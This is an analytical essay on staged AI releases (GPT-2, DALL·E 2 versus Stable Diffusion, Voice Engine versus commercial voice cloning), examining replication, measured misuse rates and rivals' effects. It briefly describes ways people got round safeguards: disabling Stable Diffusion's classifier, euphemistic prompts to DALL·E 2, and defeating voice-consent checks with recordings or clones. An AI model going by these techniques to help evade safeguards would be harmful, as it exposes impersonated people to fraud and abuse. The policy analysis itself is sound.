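| Model | Largest size | Date in 2019 | Reported cost | What the makers released |
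|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | May | – | Code and smaller versions at first |
| Leahy's copy | 1.5 billion | June | €600–800, plus free computing | Code and smaller versions; full size withheld |
| Megatron | 8.3 billion | August | – | Trained by August; no release of this size listed |
| OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | August 22 | About $50,000 of free computing | Full weights |
| CTRL | 1.6 billion | September | – | Full weights |

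### How far the laboratories cooperated

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Some of this restraint was deliberately coordinated. According to OpenAI, Grover's makers and the company Hugging Face had explicitly adopted a similar staged approach. OpenAI's choices had also become a rough upper limit for other developers. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, and justified the choice by pointing out that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were the same size.

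No contract or law enforced this ceiling. OpenAI found it hard to maintain because groups had to talk candidly about proprietary systems, and OpenAI often didn't know whom to approach. Any group that published a full-size copy would also end the ceiling. Suppose six groups are able to publish one, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so during a stage. The chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each group's chance of publishing is 20%, the chance that all six hold back falls to 26%.

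The actual number of potential defectors was larger and kept growing. Shevlane argues that an academic field is badly suited to coordinated delay because it is fragmented. One major conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations. People outside the laboratories that talked to OpenAI also mattered. Google's donated computing gave students the means to build a full-size model, and Leahy reported that nobody had asked him for formal qualifications.

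OpenGPT-2 might not have stayed private even if OpenAI had answered Gokaslan and Cohen's email. OpenAI talked to Leahy before his deadline and to the two Brown researchers only after they had published, but their models and reasons also differed. Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, because it barely worked. Gokaslan and Cohen had a working model, and they had decided to publish it because they believed that defenders needed large models to recognize machine-written text.

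### Did the copies make the last stage pointless?

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought successful replications had made withholding the model moot. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, doubted that staged release had been very useful for work so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, cites the Brown project as evidence that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. The project supports this inference, but it is not evidence that any such group tried.

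OpenAI never said that the copies had forced it to release the full model. Its November post acknowledged, without naming them, that others had released larger models since August. CTRL fits the description. OpenAI said it had continued with the original plan in order to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The same post conceded that motivated actors can replicate a model whether or not its developer publishes it.

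The last stage did very little to limit access. OpenAI withheld the full model for 77 days after the August release, and Gokaslan and Cohen's OpenGPT-2 was public for 75 of them. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that the pair's own figures suggested a slightly weaker model than GPT-2, so someone who wanted the best text still had a reason to wait. But Cornell's credibility scores suggest that, even if Gokaslan and Cohen had never published, OpenAI would have been withholding only a small improvement over the 774-million-parameter model it had already released. The full model scored 0.19 points higher, compared with a gain of 0.65 for the step before.

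The earlier stages did better. The public had no working full-size model for the first 189 days, even though several groups had built one. OpenAI had said in February that it wanted such a delay, and other laboratories helped by cooperating. The rarity of the feared misuse, which defenders of the staged release cite, doesn't show that the delay prevented much harm. If misuse stayed rare after anyone could download a full-size model, then withholding that model earlier can't have prevented much. OpenAI offered a simpler explanation, that misuse would become more likely once generated text was more reliable and coherent. Five years later, in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, drew the lesson that someone can be right about what is coming and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

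Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the delay slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. This seems overstated. OpenAI built its 95% detector by training a different, much smaller model on samples of GPT-2's output, and it had published such samples from all four model sizes in May, so outsiders could have done much the same. But without the full weights, they couldn't retrain the model as a real propagandist might and test whether detectors still worked.

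Most of what OpenAI learned during the last stage didn't depend on rivals. Cornell could score the full model, Middlebury could retrain it, and OpenAI could test its detector whether or not OpenGPT-2 existed.

### What "no strong evidence of misuse" could show

The copies could affect only the finding about misuse in society, and they affected it less than they would have affected a hosted preview. On the forums that OpenAI was reading, a spammer boasting about OpenGPT-2 would have been about as visible as one boasting about GPT-2. In the notation used earlier, OpenAI had an imprecise view of *E*, the total, rather than a precise view of *D*, its own share.

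The bigger problem was that OpenAI could easily have missed misuse of GPT-2. Suppose it thought a serious covert campaign was as likely as not, and that it had a one-in-ten chance of noticing one. Finding nothing would lower the probability of a campaign only from 50% to 47%. OpenAI was presumably much more likely to notice amateurs who discuss their plans in public, so finding nothing is decent evidence that they were not using GPT-2 on a large scale. It is almost no evidence about states or careful professionals, who could also have trained their own model without telling anyone.

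The finding also supported the decision only indirectly. Before November 5, the public could misuse only the three smaller versions of GPT-2, so OpenAI had to extrapolate from their record, with help from Cornell's scores, to justify publishing the full model. Direct evidence about a public model of that size could come only from OpenGPT-2 or CTRL, which had been available for weeks. OpenAI's November post reports no separate findings about either.

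## DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI began a preview of DALL·E 2, a model that turns a written description into an image. It kept the model on its own servers, where it could log each request and refuse the ones that broke its rules. This let OpenAI measure the rate of misuse. With GPT-2 in 2019, it could only guess what people did with the model, because they ran it on their own machines. By late August, a startup called Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download and run without OpenAI's filters. The rate OpenAI had measured was then a poor guide to how people misused image generators in general.

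### The two releases on one timeline

In February 2022, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI took the advice and let in about 400 people: employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and creatives. OpenAI's figure is 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, which probably leaves out its staff. On May 18 it began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. At that pace it could have admitted about 9,000 more by July 20, when it announced a paid beta and started inviting a million people.

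By then, Midjourney, a small research lab, had opened its own image generator to anyone with an account on the chat service Discord. Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* reports that the lab first let everyone in for 24 hours to test its servers, and fully opened the beta two days later. The Decoder's *Midjourney* dates the opening to a week after DALL·E's beta, but Schultz (2022) was already comparing the two betas on July 21 in *A.I.-Generated Art*, and other accounts date Midjourney's opening to mid-July.

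Stability AI also staged its release of Stable Diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports a hosted test in which more than 10,000 people made 1.7 million images a day. On August 10 the company offered the model to about 1,000 researchers, according to ActuIA, and promised a public release soon. Someone leaked the weights before the public release. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, which relies on a single TechCrunch article, records a leak on the forum 4chan and dates the incident to August 17.

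| Date in 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Rival models |
|---|---|---|
| April | Preview for a few hundred people | |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 new users a week | |
| Mid-July | | Midjourney opens to everyone |
| July 20 | Paid beta; OpenAI starts inviting a million people | |
| August 10 | | After a hosted test, about 1,000 researchers get Stable Diffusion |
| About August 17 | | Leaked weights circulate on 4chan |
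| August 22 | | Anyone can download Stable Diffusion |
| September 28 | Waitlist ends | |

The dates for DALL·E 2 come from OpenAI's announcements at the time and, for the end of the waitlist, from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). The current version of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the preview to March, the weekly admissions to April and the beta to June, each a month too early. An archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2022) has the right months.

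Stability AI's restricted stage lasted about a week, and extending it much further would have been hard because any researcher with the model file could leak it. If each of 1,000 researchers had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI could keep adding users without this risk because none of them had a copy of the model.

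### What the preview measured

By May 18, users had made over 3 million images with DALL·E 2, Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. The implied rate is at most

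0.0005 × 0.30 = 0.00015,

or about 150 confirmed violations per million images downloaded or shared. OpenAI did not say how many of the 3 million its users had downloaded or shared. If they had downloaded or shared every one, the total would be about 450 violations at most.

This rate is a ceiling on confirmed violations, and the true number could be higher. Reviewers checked what the automated system flagged, so if it caught one violation in ten, the real ceiling would be 1,500 per million. The rate also excludes requests that the filters blocked, which might have better shown what people were trying to do. It doesn't reflect severity either. The policy banned political images as well as sexual and violent ones, so a violation could be as mild as a cartoon of a senator or much worse.

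The early users were also unusual. OpenAI had chosen most of them, they had accounts that others were waiting for, and they knew the company was watching. OpenAI had also removed the most explicit images from the training data and asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. The figure of 150 per million was measured under all of these conditions. Someone who wanted a fake nude of a classmate was unlikely to be among the invited artists, and the model would have been bad at making one.

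Stable Diffusion removed nearly all of these obstacles. It came with a classifier meant to catch unwanted images, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could easily adjust its settings. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew add in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that the classifier worked poorly and that users could switch it off. The model also lacked DALL·E 2's block on pictures of public figures, as ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted a few days before the release. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of video memory, so it could run on a good gaming computer. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, thought the crucial difference from DALL·E was that Stability AI had released the whole model. People could therefore change it as well as run it, and they soon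 had tools for teaching it a particular person's face from a handful of photographs.

*D*, the misuse of OpenAI's model, may have stayed as low as before, but *S*, the misuse of everyone else's, had gone from small to unknown. The preview probably lost few misusers to Stable Diffusion, because it had admitted few. The bigger change was for people whom OpenAI's waitlist and filters had kept from using a good image generator. From August, they could use one for free.

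OpenAI's request about faces makes the comparison even harder. Faking pictures of real people turned out to be one of the main abuses of open image models. OpenAI had good reason to keep such pictures out of its preview, but that kept it from learning how many people wanted to make them.

### Lessons that kept their value

OpenAI did learn a good deal about its own product. It first asked users to follow a rule about faces, and by July it had built that rule into the system. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), DALL·E rejected uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict celebrities or politicians, and used other techniques to avoid generating photorealistic faces of real people. OpenAI also made its filters more accurate, so they blocked more of what its policy forbade while still allowing creative work.

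Bias was the other main subject. Before the preview, OpenAI had found that filtering sexual content out of the training data made DALL·E 2 draw fewer women overall, Vox reported. Requests for lawyers or flight attendants also tended to produce stereotypes. Early users' reports of biased images helped OpenAI design and test a correction for prompts that describe a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. OpenAI reported that with the correction, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but it didn't give the number of users or the percentages behind that ratio.

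These findings remained true after a rival's release. OpenAI has kept checking requests in its later image generators. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes classifiers that screen prompts, along with refusals by ChatGPT, which had become part of the system. In 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* described separate checks on the request, on any uploaded picture and on the finished image. Nobody has shown how much of this design came from the preview, but OpenAI was still working on the same problems four years later.

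OpenAI's safeguards for DALL·E 2 did not protect anyone from a downloaded model. Its bias correction and many of its filters sit around the model rather than inside it, and someone running an open model decides which of these layers to keep. In July 2023, Stability AI tried to put protections into the model itself with an update meant to stop some of the most objectionable images, but Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* points out that people can remove them or keep using an older version.

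### What people did with open image models

Signs of abuse appeared within weeks. Reddit banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography, at least two of them named after Stable Diffusion, for breaking its rules on intimate images made without consent. Casper and colleagues, who wrote about the bans that year, also looked for cases where people had got particularly offensive images from DALL·E 2 and knew of no clear success. They found posts from users who had tried euphemisms such as "transparent swimsuit" and had often lost their accounts. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with OpenAI's low rate, and DALL·E 2's filters seem to have worked on the people who used it.

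The most serious evidence concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British nonprofit that finds such material and works to have it removed. For its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), analysts spent a month on one dark-web forum and found 20,254 AI-generated images. They picked out 11,108 that looked potentially criminal, and 12 analysts assessed these in 87.5 hours, or less than half a minute per image, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. They judged 2,978 to be illegal under UK law, of which 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real photographs, as Munoz Aroca (2023) reported in *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI generated child sexual abuse images*. The study established that the abuse was happening on a large scale on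 this forum, but not how common it was elsewhere, because the analysts had gone to a forum where they expected to find it.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 13 videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. It gives a two-year total of 15,036 items, so still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. IWF analysts say that several open video models came out in 2025 and immediately became popular with offenders, and that people who had been making stills may have moved to video. The IWF also warns that its counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the 14% increase is not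 a measure of how fast the crime grew.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of which models offenders choose. Open models remain their "tool of choice" because they run offline, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. On dark-web forums, analysts saw offenders warn each other against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the company might keep data and trace them. Some forums banned members who tried to use one. This evidence is limited to what offenders write where the IWF can see it, on forums whose members care a great deal about anonymity, so other misusers may choose differently.

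*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) measures a different abuse, images of identifiable adults. It studies the small add-ons that people train to make an open model produce a particular person's likeness. The Oxford researchers collected data on all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some creators reported training on as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised that the training took 15 minutes.

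The team then examined 15,349 of the more heavily used variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They labeled each one by hand from its name and description, and found about 2,080 that were meant to depict real people, 96% of them women. Such variants made up 29% of those based on Flux and 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion. Uploads of "Celebrity" models also jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, but it suggests that a better open model can still add to the problem two years after a good one became available.

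Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and download counts do not measure the number of victims. One copy of a model might be used to make thousands of images or none. The tags are also not enough to establish how many of the models are for sexual use. Creators tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and only 0.2% as "nude," but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so they had a reason to understate sexual use. The study also did not cover anything that people share privately.

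Both bodies of evidence show kinds of abuse, involving thousands of models and images, that OpenAI's preview could not have detected however thorough it was. They can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of 150 per million, because nobody knows how many images people make with open models.

### Did the preview invite the copies?

Casper and colleagues argue that OpenAI helped bring about Stable Diffusion and shares responsibility for the resulting harm. They accept that OpenAI's safeguards worked on DALL·E 2 itself, but the preview proved that such a model was possible, and the accompanying paper described much of the method. Even without technical details, they argue, a successful demonstration makes it easier to raise money for a copy. Neither the copy's developer nor its users have to accept the original's terms of use. The overall level of access therefore depends on the least restrictive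 release, not on OpenAI's waitlist.

A shorter version of the essay, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat*, argues that originating a capability is much harder than copying it and takes more money and talent, so there are few originators and regulators can find them. Casper and colleagues want developers to answer for all the foreseeable consequences of a release, including copies. They also want researchers to do less work on risky general-purpose models.

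They fault OpenAI's risk assessment for hardly mentioning copies, which is a little unfair. Vox quotes a passage from OpenAI's published document on the model's risks, in which OpenAI warns that the preview's "demonstration of the potential of this technology" could lead others to invest more. But the passage doesn't include any plan for dealing with that danger, so the criticism is fair on that point.

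Readers commented on both versions. One objected that if OpenAI had held back, somebody else would have built the model, and that preventing people from sharing such models would require an unacceptable degree of control over the internet. The same reader asked how many people had actually been harmed, and compared the essay to a case against film in the 1910s because it could carry propaganda. Another pointed out that people use cameras for sex crimes and that society does not restrict cameras for that reason. A third preferred to punish people for making pornographic deepfakes rather than for making image generators. On the shorter version, a reader defended free tools for artists who can't afford paid ones.

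Casper and colleagues answered that they were not proposing government bans, and that a 2019 study had already counted about 15,000 deepfakes online, before the tools became easy to use. They conceded that generators of offensive images were probably always coming, but "not this soon," and argued that each month of delay gives lawmakers and safety researchers more time.

Their case therefore depends on how much sooner Stable Diffusion arrived because of the preview. Stability AI's launch announcement lists DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen among the model's influences, but it puts latent diffusion first, which was earlier work by the researchers who led the project. OpenAI's clearest material contribution was CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which it had released for free in January 2021. Stability AI used a CLIP-based model to select its training pictures. Open-source developers had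 been building image generators on CLIP throughout 2021, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. As early as April 2022, Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers were eager to release DALL·E 2 because they saw others catching up.

This evidence suggests that an open model of similar quality was already on its way. The preview may well have sped up its arrival by attracting money and attention, but nobody has estimated by how many weeks or months. Because several groups were close behind in 2022, the argument that previews speed up competitors is weaker for DALL·E 2 than as a warning about the next capability. A public preview gives away more when the developer is far ahead and outsiders doubt that the capability is possible.

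If the argument is even partly right, a preview shortens its own lead time. In Commey's model, publicity would raise λ, the rate at which others obtain a substitute. A developer could limit this by testing under confidentiality agreements, but it would then lose most of what it could learn from a large and varied group of users.

### Why OpenAI ended the waitlist

OpenAI said it was opening DALL·E to everyone on September 28 because its safety systems had improved. It credited real-world use for the improvement, and cited filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and new ways of detecting misuse. The announcement doesn't mention competitors. VentureBeat linked the news to Midjourney and Stable Diffusion the same day, but that was a reporter's framing and isn't evidence of what OpenAI's managers discussed.

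The timing gives OpenAI's explanation some support. Its largest expansion of access came on July 20, a month before Stable Diffusion's release, when it went from admitting 1,000 people a week to inviting a million. Midjourney had opened only days earlier, but Vice's report on that opening mentions that OpenAI had recently surveyed its testers about prices, so a paid service was probably already in preparation. Dropping the waitlist in late September was a modest step by comparison, since DALL·E already had more than 1.5 million active users making over 2 million images a day.

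However, Brundage's remark shows that OpenAI's staff were thinking about rivals from the beginning. Those rivals had also started to take OpenAI's customers, and a waitlist was harder to justify when the people on it could use another product the same day. DALL·E charged $15 for 115 prompts, while Midjourney offered unlimited use for $30 a month. Schultz quotes a user who complained of needing 10 to 20 attempts to get close to a usable picture, and reports that several others planned to switch to Midjourney over the price.

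OpenAI could have made its explanation much more convincing by updating the violation rate it published in May. In its July and September announcements, it said its filters had improved but gave no new rate. A rate for the million people invited in July would have been far more informative than one for a few hundred chosen users, and OpenAI should have been able to calculate it from its monitoring. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether misuse stayed low as the users became more typical of the public.

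Most likely, OpenAI had long intended to open DALL·E to the public, was satisfied with its filters, and became less willing to wait because of its rivals. How much the rivals affected the timing can only be inferred. OpenAI also had a reasonable argument for opening that it did not make. By September, anyone on the waitlist with bad intentions could download Stable Diffusion, while anyone OpenAI let in would be subject to its filters. Keeping the waitlist would have inconvenienced many illustrators and stopped very few abusers, even if the filters had not improved since July.

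## Voice Engine and the commercial market for cloned voices, from 2024

On March 29, 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. By then, the startup ElevenLabs had been offering voice cloning to the public for more than a year. OpenAI had a lead with GPT-2 and DALL·E 2 until others caught up. But it built Voice Engine in late 2022, so its lead in voice cloning lasted a few months at most and ended before the preview began. OpenAI has still kept voice cloning restricted since then.

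### What OpenAI previewed

*Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts. To read a text in someone's voice, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how that person would have spoken. It needs no retraining for a new speaker, so anyone who can give it a sample of a voice can copy that voice.

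OpenAI therefore released preset voices to the public but let only a few partners supply their own voice samples. ChatGPT's voice mode launched with the model in September 2023, and an API with six preset voices followed that November. Professional actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each preset. The partners began testing in late 2023.

Reports of the number of partners differ because OpenAI changed its plans. The best source is *OpenAI Unveils Audio Feature That Read Texts, Clones Human Voices* (2024), a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A spokesperson said about 10 developers had the model. At a press briefing earlier that month, OpenAI had said it would admit up to 100 through an application process, but it cut the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists.

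OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) names five partners. Age of Learning made educational recordings, HeyGen translated videos, Dimagi trained community health workers in languages such as Swahili, and Livox gave voices to people who cannot speak. Doctors at the health system Lifespan restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor, using a video she had recorded for a school project.

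The partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent or legal right. They had to get the original speaker's explicit consent, tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored use. It said the tests and its conversations with outsiders would inform its decision on "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale." It also thought any broad release should include a check that speakers were knowingly adding their voices and a block on voices too similar to those of prominent people.

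### What was already on sale

ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users were posting abusive clips in cloned celebrity voices, and the company limited cloning to paying customers. ElevenLabs learned within a week how people would misuse the tool, but that misuse harmed the people whose voices were cloned.

Criminals had been cloning voices for years by 2024. In 2019, a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 abroad on the instructions of someone impersonating the manager's boss. In 2020, a bank manager in Hong Kong authorized $35 million in transfers for someone impersonating a client. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) published letters from Senator Maggie Hassan to ElevenLabs and its competitor Lovo in which she described both cases.

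The best-known misuse of a cloned voice occurred while OpenAI's partners were testing Voice Engine. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the presidential primary. Justin Brookman of the nonprofit Consumer Reports testified to the Senate that a political consultant and a magician had made it with ElevenLabs (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). The consultant later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine.

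Attribution was unusually quick in this case. On January 25, within days of the call, Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, published its finding about which software had been used to make it. Pindrop had a recording to analyze, but a grandparent who answers a scam call usually doesn't.

The robocall may also explain why OpenAI cut its preview from 100 developers to 10. A rival's customers caused a scandal at the start of an election year, and OpenAI cited the election when it explained its caution. It attributed the cut itself only to outside feedback, so any influence of the robocall is an inference. In the earlier cases, a rival's release gave the developer a reason to move faster, whereas the robocall may have given OpenAI a reason to hold back.

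OpenAI's competitors in March 2024 included a number of startups that already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). Two months later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to clone eight politicians' voices with six popular tools. It concluded that such tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections," Michigan Public (2024) reported.

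People could also clone voices without dealing with a company. The startup Coqui published the weights of XTTS-v2 in November 2023 and announced in January 2024 that it was shutting down, but the model stayed in circulation. Another startup, MyShell, released OpenVoice around the same time. Users of the forum Hacker News discussed running such models on their own computers and combining XTTS-v2 with a separate voice converter. In May 2025, Resemble AI, which sells a hosted cloning service, released an open model called Chatterbox.

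### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice-cloning products and published the results in March 2025. It chose free or cheap products whose safeguards varied, then tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* reports that Consumer Reports also sent the companies questions and read their privacy policies.

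It mainly checked whether a product had any technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. It also looked at how much the companies found out about their customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address.

| Product | Check on consent | Result | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A box to tick | Cloned easily | $5 |
| Speechify | A box to tick | Cloned easily | Free |
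| PlayHT | A box to tick | Cloned easily | Free |
| Lovo | A box to tick | Cloned easily | Free |
| Resemble AI | A live recording | Bypassed by playing a recording from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Somewhat effective | Free |

Consumer Reports found that four of the six products lacked basic safeguards against unauthorized cloning. NBC Miami counted five with safeguards that were easy to bypass, because it included Resemble AI. Both counts are defensible, but the second is more relevant to fraud. The test covered only six products and used one employee's voice, so it can't support a failure rate for the whole market. It does show that in early 2025 a person with an email address and a clip from social media could clone someone else's voice for free.

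Even Descript's check had a weakness. NBC Miami reported that a recorded consent statement is difficult to fake except by cloning the voice with another service. If a competitor will clone the voice without asking for consent, an impostor can use that clone to read the statement. Findings about a developer's own safeguards usually keep their value when rivals appear, but findings about this check lose some of theirs, because a test done before such competitors existed would have made it look stronger than it is now.

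### What ten partners could teach

OpenAI's pilot was well suited to discovering uses for cloned voices. The Lifespan doctors learned that an old video from school contained enough speech to clone a voice, which no laboratory test of fraud would have shown. HeyGen's translations showed that the model keeps a French speaker's accent when it generates English. Partners could also find out whether the watermark survived ordinary editing or whether consent forms confused patients, though OpenAI published no such findings.

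It could teach OpenAI almost nothing about fraud, simply because of who was in it. Suppose one in every 1,000 customers of a cloning service is a fraudster. Ten customers chosen at random would include at least one fraudster with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

With the 100 developers that OpenAI originally planned, the probability would be about 10%, and reaching 95% would take roughly 3,000 developers. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the probability for the actual pilot, because OpenAI did not choose its partners at random. A children's education company and a hospital are much less likely to defraud anyone than a random customer. The partners also could not let their own users create voices, which kept strangers from gaining access that way.

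Such a group was almost certain not to commit fraud whether or not cloned voices were dangerous, so the absence of fraud should hardly have changed anyone's mind. This would have been true even if OpenAI had been the only company with the technology. Because rivals also offered it, the missing evidence could be found among the customers of ElevenLabs and similar services.

Most of that evidence is still not public. In April 2026, Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how many had tried to clone the voices on its list of protected public figures, and how often it caught unauthorized cloning only after the clone existed. Outsiders would learn far more about misuse from the answers than OpenAI could have learned from its partners. Hassan had to ask for this information more than three years after the product launched, which shows how little outsiders learn about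 a rival's experience.

### How much fraud involves a cloned voice

Nobody has a good estimate of how often audio scams use AI. NBC Miami reported in 2025 that there was little research on the question, and the large figures in circulation do not measure it.

The most quoted figure is a May 2024 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in US fraud losses by 2027. It covers fake videos and documents as well as voices. The Consumer Federation of America cites FBI figures for 2025, when more than 201,000 older scam victims reported losing over $7.7 billion in total. These are reported losses rather than a forecast, but they include scams that didn't involve a voice. The total also doesn't show how much was lost to scams that used cloned voices. A 1% share would be about $77 million, and a 20% share would be about $1.5 billion.

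An increase in losses isn't much help either. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* cites an analysis by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The analysis found that reports from older people who lost $10,000 or more to scammers posing as government agencies or businesses had increased more than fourfold since 2020. But a scammer can pose as a tax official without imitating a particular person's voice.

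A few individual cases offer more specific evidence. In 2024, police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of reports of calls with allegedly AI-altered voices. The calls deceived at least two residents, one of whom paid $5,000. A New York man went to prison in 2025 for his role in taking around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. One victim described hearing "my son's voice full of terror."

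Consumer Reports also asked its members for stories about the crime. One member who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence had still been fooled by someone posing as a nephew. Stories collected this way give examples of the crime but don't show how common it is.

Victims also can't reliably tell whether a scammer used a cloned voice. Scammers posed as grandchildren long before voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent may mistake an ordinary impostor for the real grandchild and later assume the voice was AI. But a victim who never suspects a clone won't report one. Hassan cites a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid that found people poorly equipped to detect cloned voices. Reports could therefore overstate or understate the problem, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

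Some AI voice scams don't involve cloning. A criminal running a romance scam needs a pleasant voice that matches the photographs, and an invented voice works as well as a copied one. ElevenLabs advertised hundreds of "flirty" voices. OpenAI's restriction on samples doesn't prevent this kind of fraud, and its own preset voices, public since 2023, might be good enough for a scammer.

### The warning to banks

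OpenAI also meant the preview to persuade others to prepare. It urged banks to phase out voice authentication, in which a customer's voice serves as a password. It also called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI, and better ways to trace the origin of audio. In June 2024, it said the aim of the preview was to raise awareness and support these goals.

A rival's release does not defeat the purpose of warning banks the way it defeats learning about fraud. If anything, banks have more reason to listen when criminals can already buy the product. But OpenAI's warning would have been more useful earlier. A Vice reporter had used an AI-generated voice to get into a bank account in February 2023, 13 months before. OpenAI could still add the authority of a well-known company that was holding back its own product, and PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry,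 opened its report with the advice to banks.

OpenAI could also have issued the warning without a pilot, by publishing recordings and the same advice. It had been demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, months before the partners began testing.

Evidence that banks acted on the advice is hard to find, and some evidence suggests that not all of them did. In November 2024, eight months after the announcement, the BBC reported that a customer's cloned voice had got past bank security checks. At a Federal Reserve conference on large banks in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of a "fraud crisis". Hassan's letters of April 2026 still list bypassing banks' voice checks among the things cloned voices can do. These sources don't show how many banks have dropped the method without announcing it, or why.

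Regulators responded more visibly to actual misuse than to the preview. The Federal Communications Commission declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024, after the fake Biden call and before OpenAI's announcement. The FTC had begun work on a rule against impersonating individuals, but in 2025 Consumer Reports and more than 75,000 consumers asked it to restart that work. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked federal and state regulators to investigate Speechify, one of the four companies that had failed the Consumer Reports test. All of this pressure targeted products already on sale. OpenAI may have influenced officials in private meetings, but there is no public evidence that the preview changed a rule or a bank's practice.

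### Custom voices in late 2026

OpenAI never opened voice cloning to everyone. In June 2024, it said Voice Engine was "not widely available yet" and that GPT-4o, its new model with built-in audio, would speak only in preset voices. In December 2025, it announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, a feature that copies a voice from a recording, but access was still limited to eligible customers, who had to contact its sales staff. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, gave safe use as the reason for the limit and presented the feature as a way for companies to speak to customers in a distinctive brand voice.

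The same limit remains in OpenAI's current guide for developers, which doesn't use the name Voice Engine. An approved organization can create at most 20 voices from recordings. For each voice, the speaker must record a fixed sentence of consent, available in 16 languages, and the voice in the sample must match that recording. OpenAI had recommended this kind of check in 2024 to confirm that speakers know their voices are being cloned. As with Descript's check, someone could pass it by having another company's clone read the sentence, unless OpenAI can recognize synthetic speech. Vetting customers first makes such an attack less likely.

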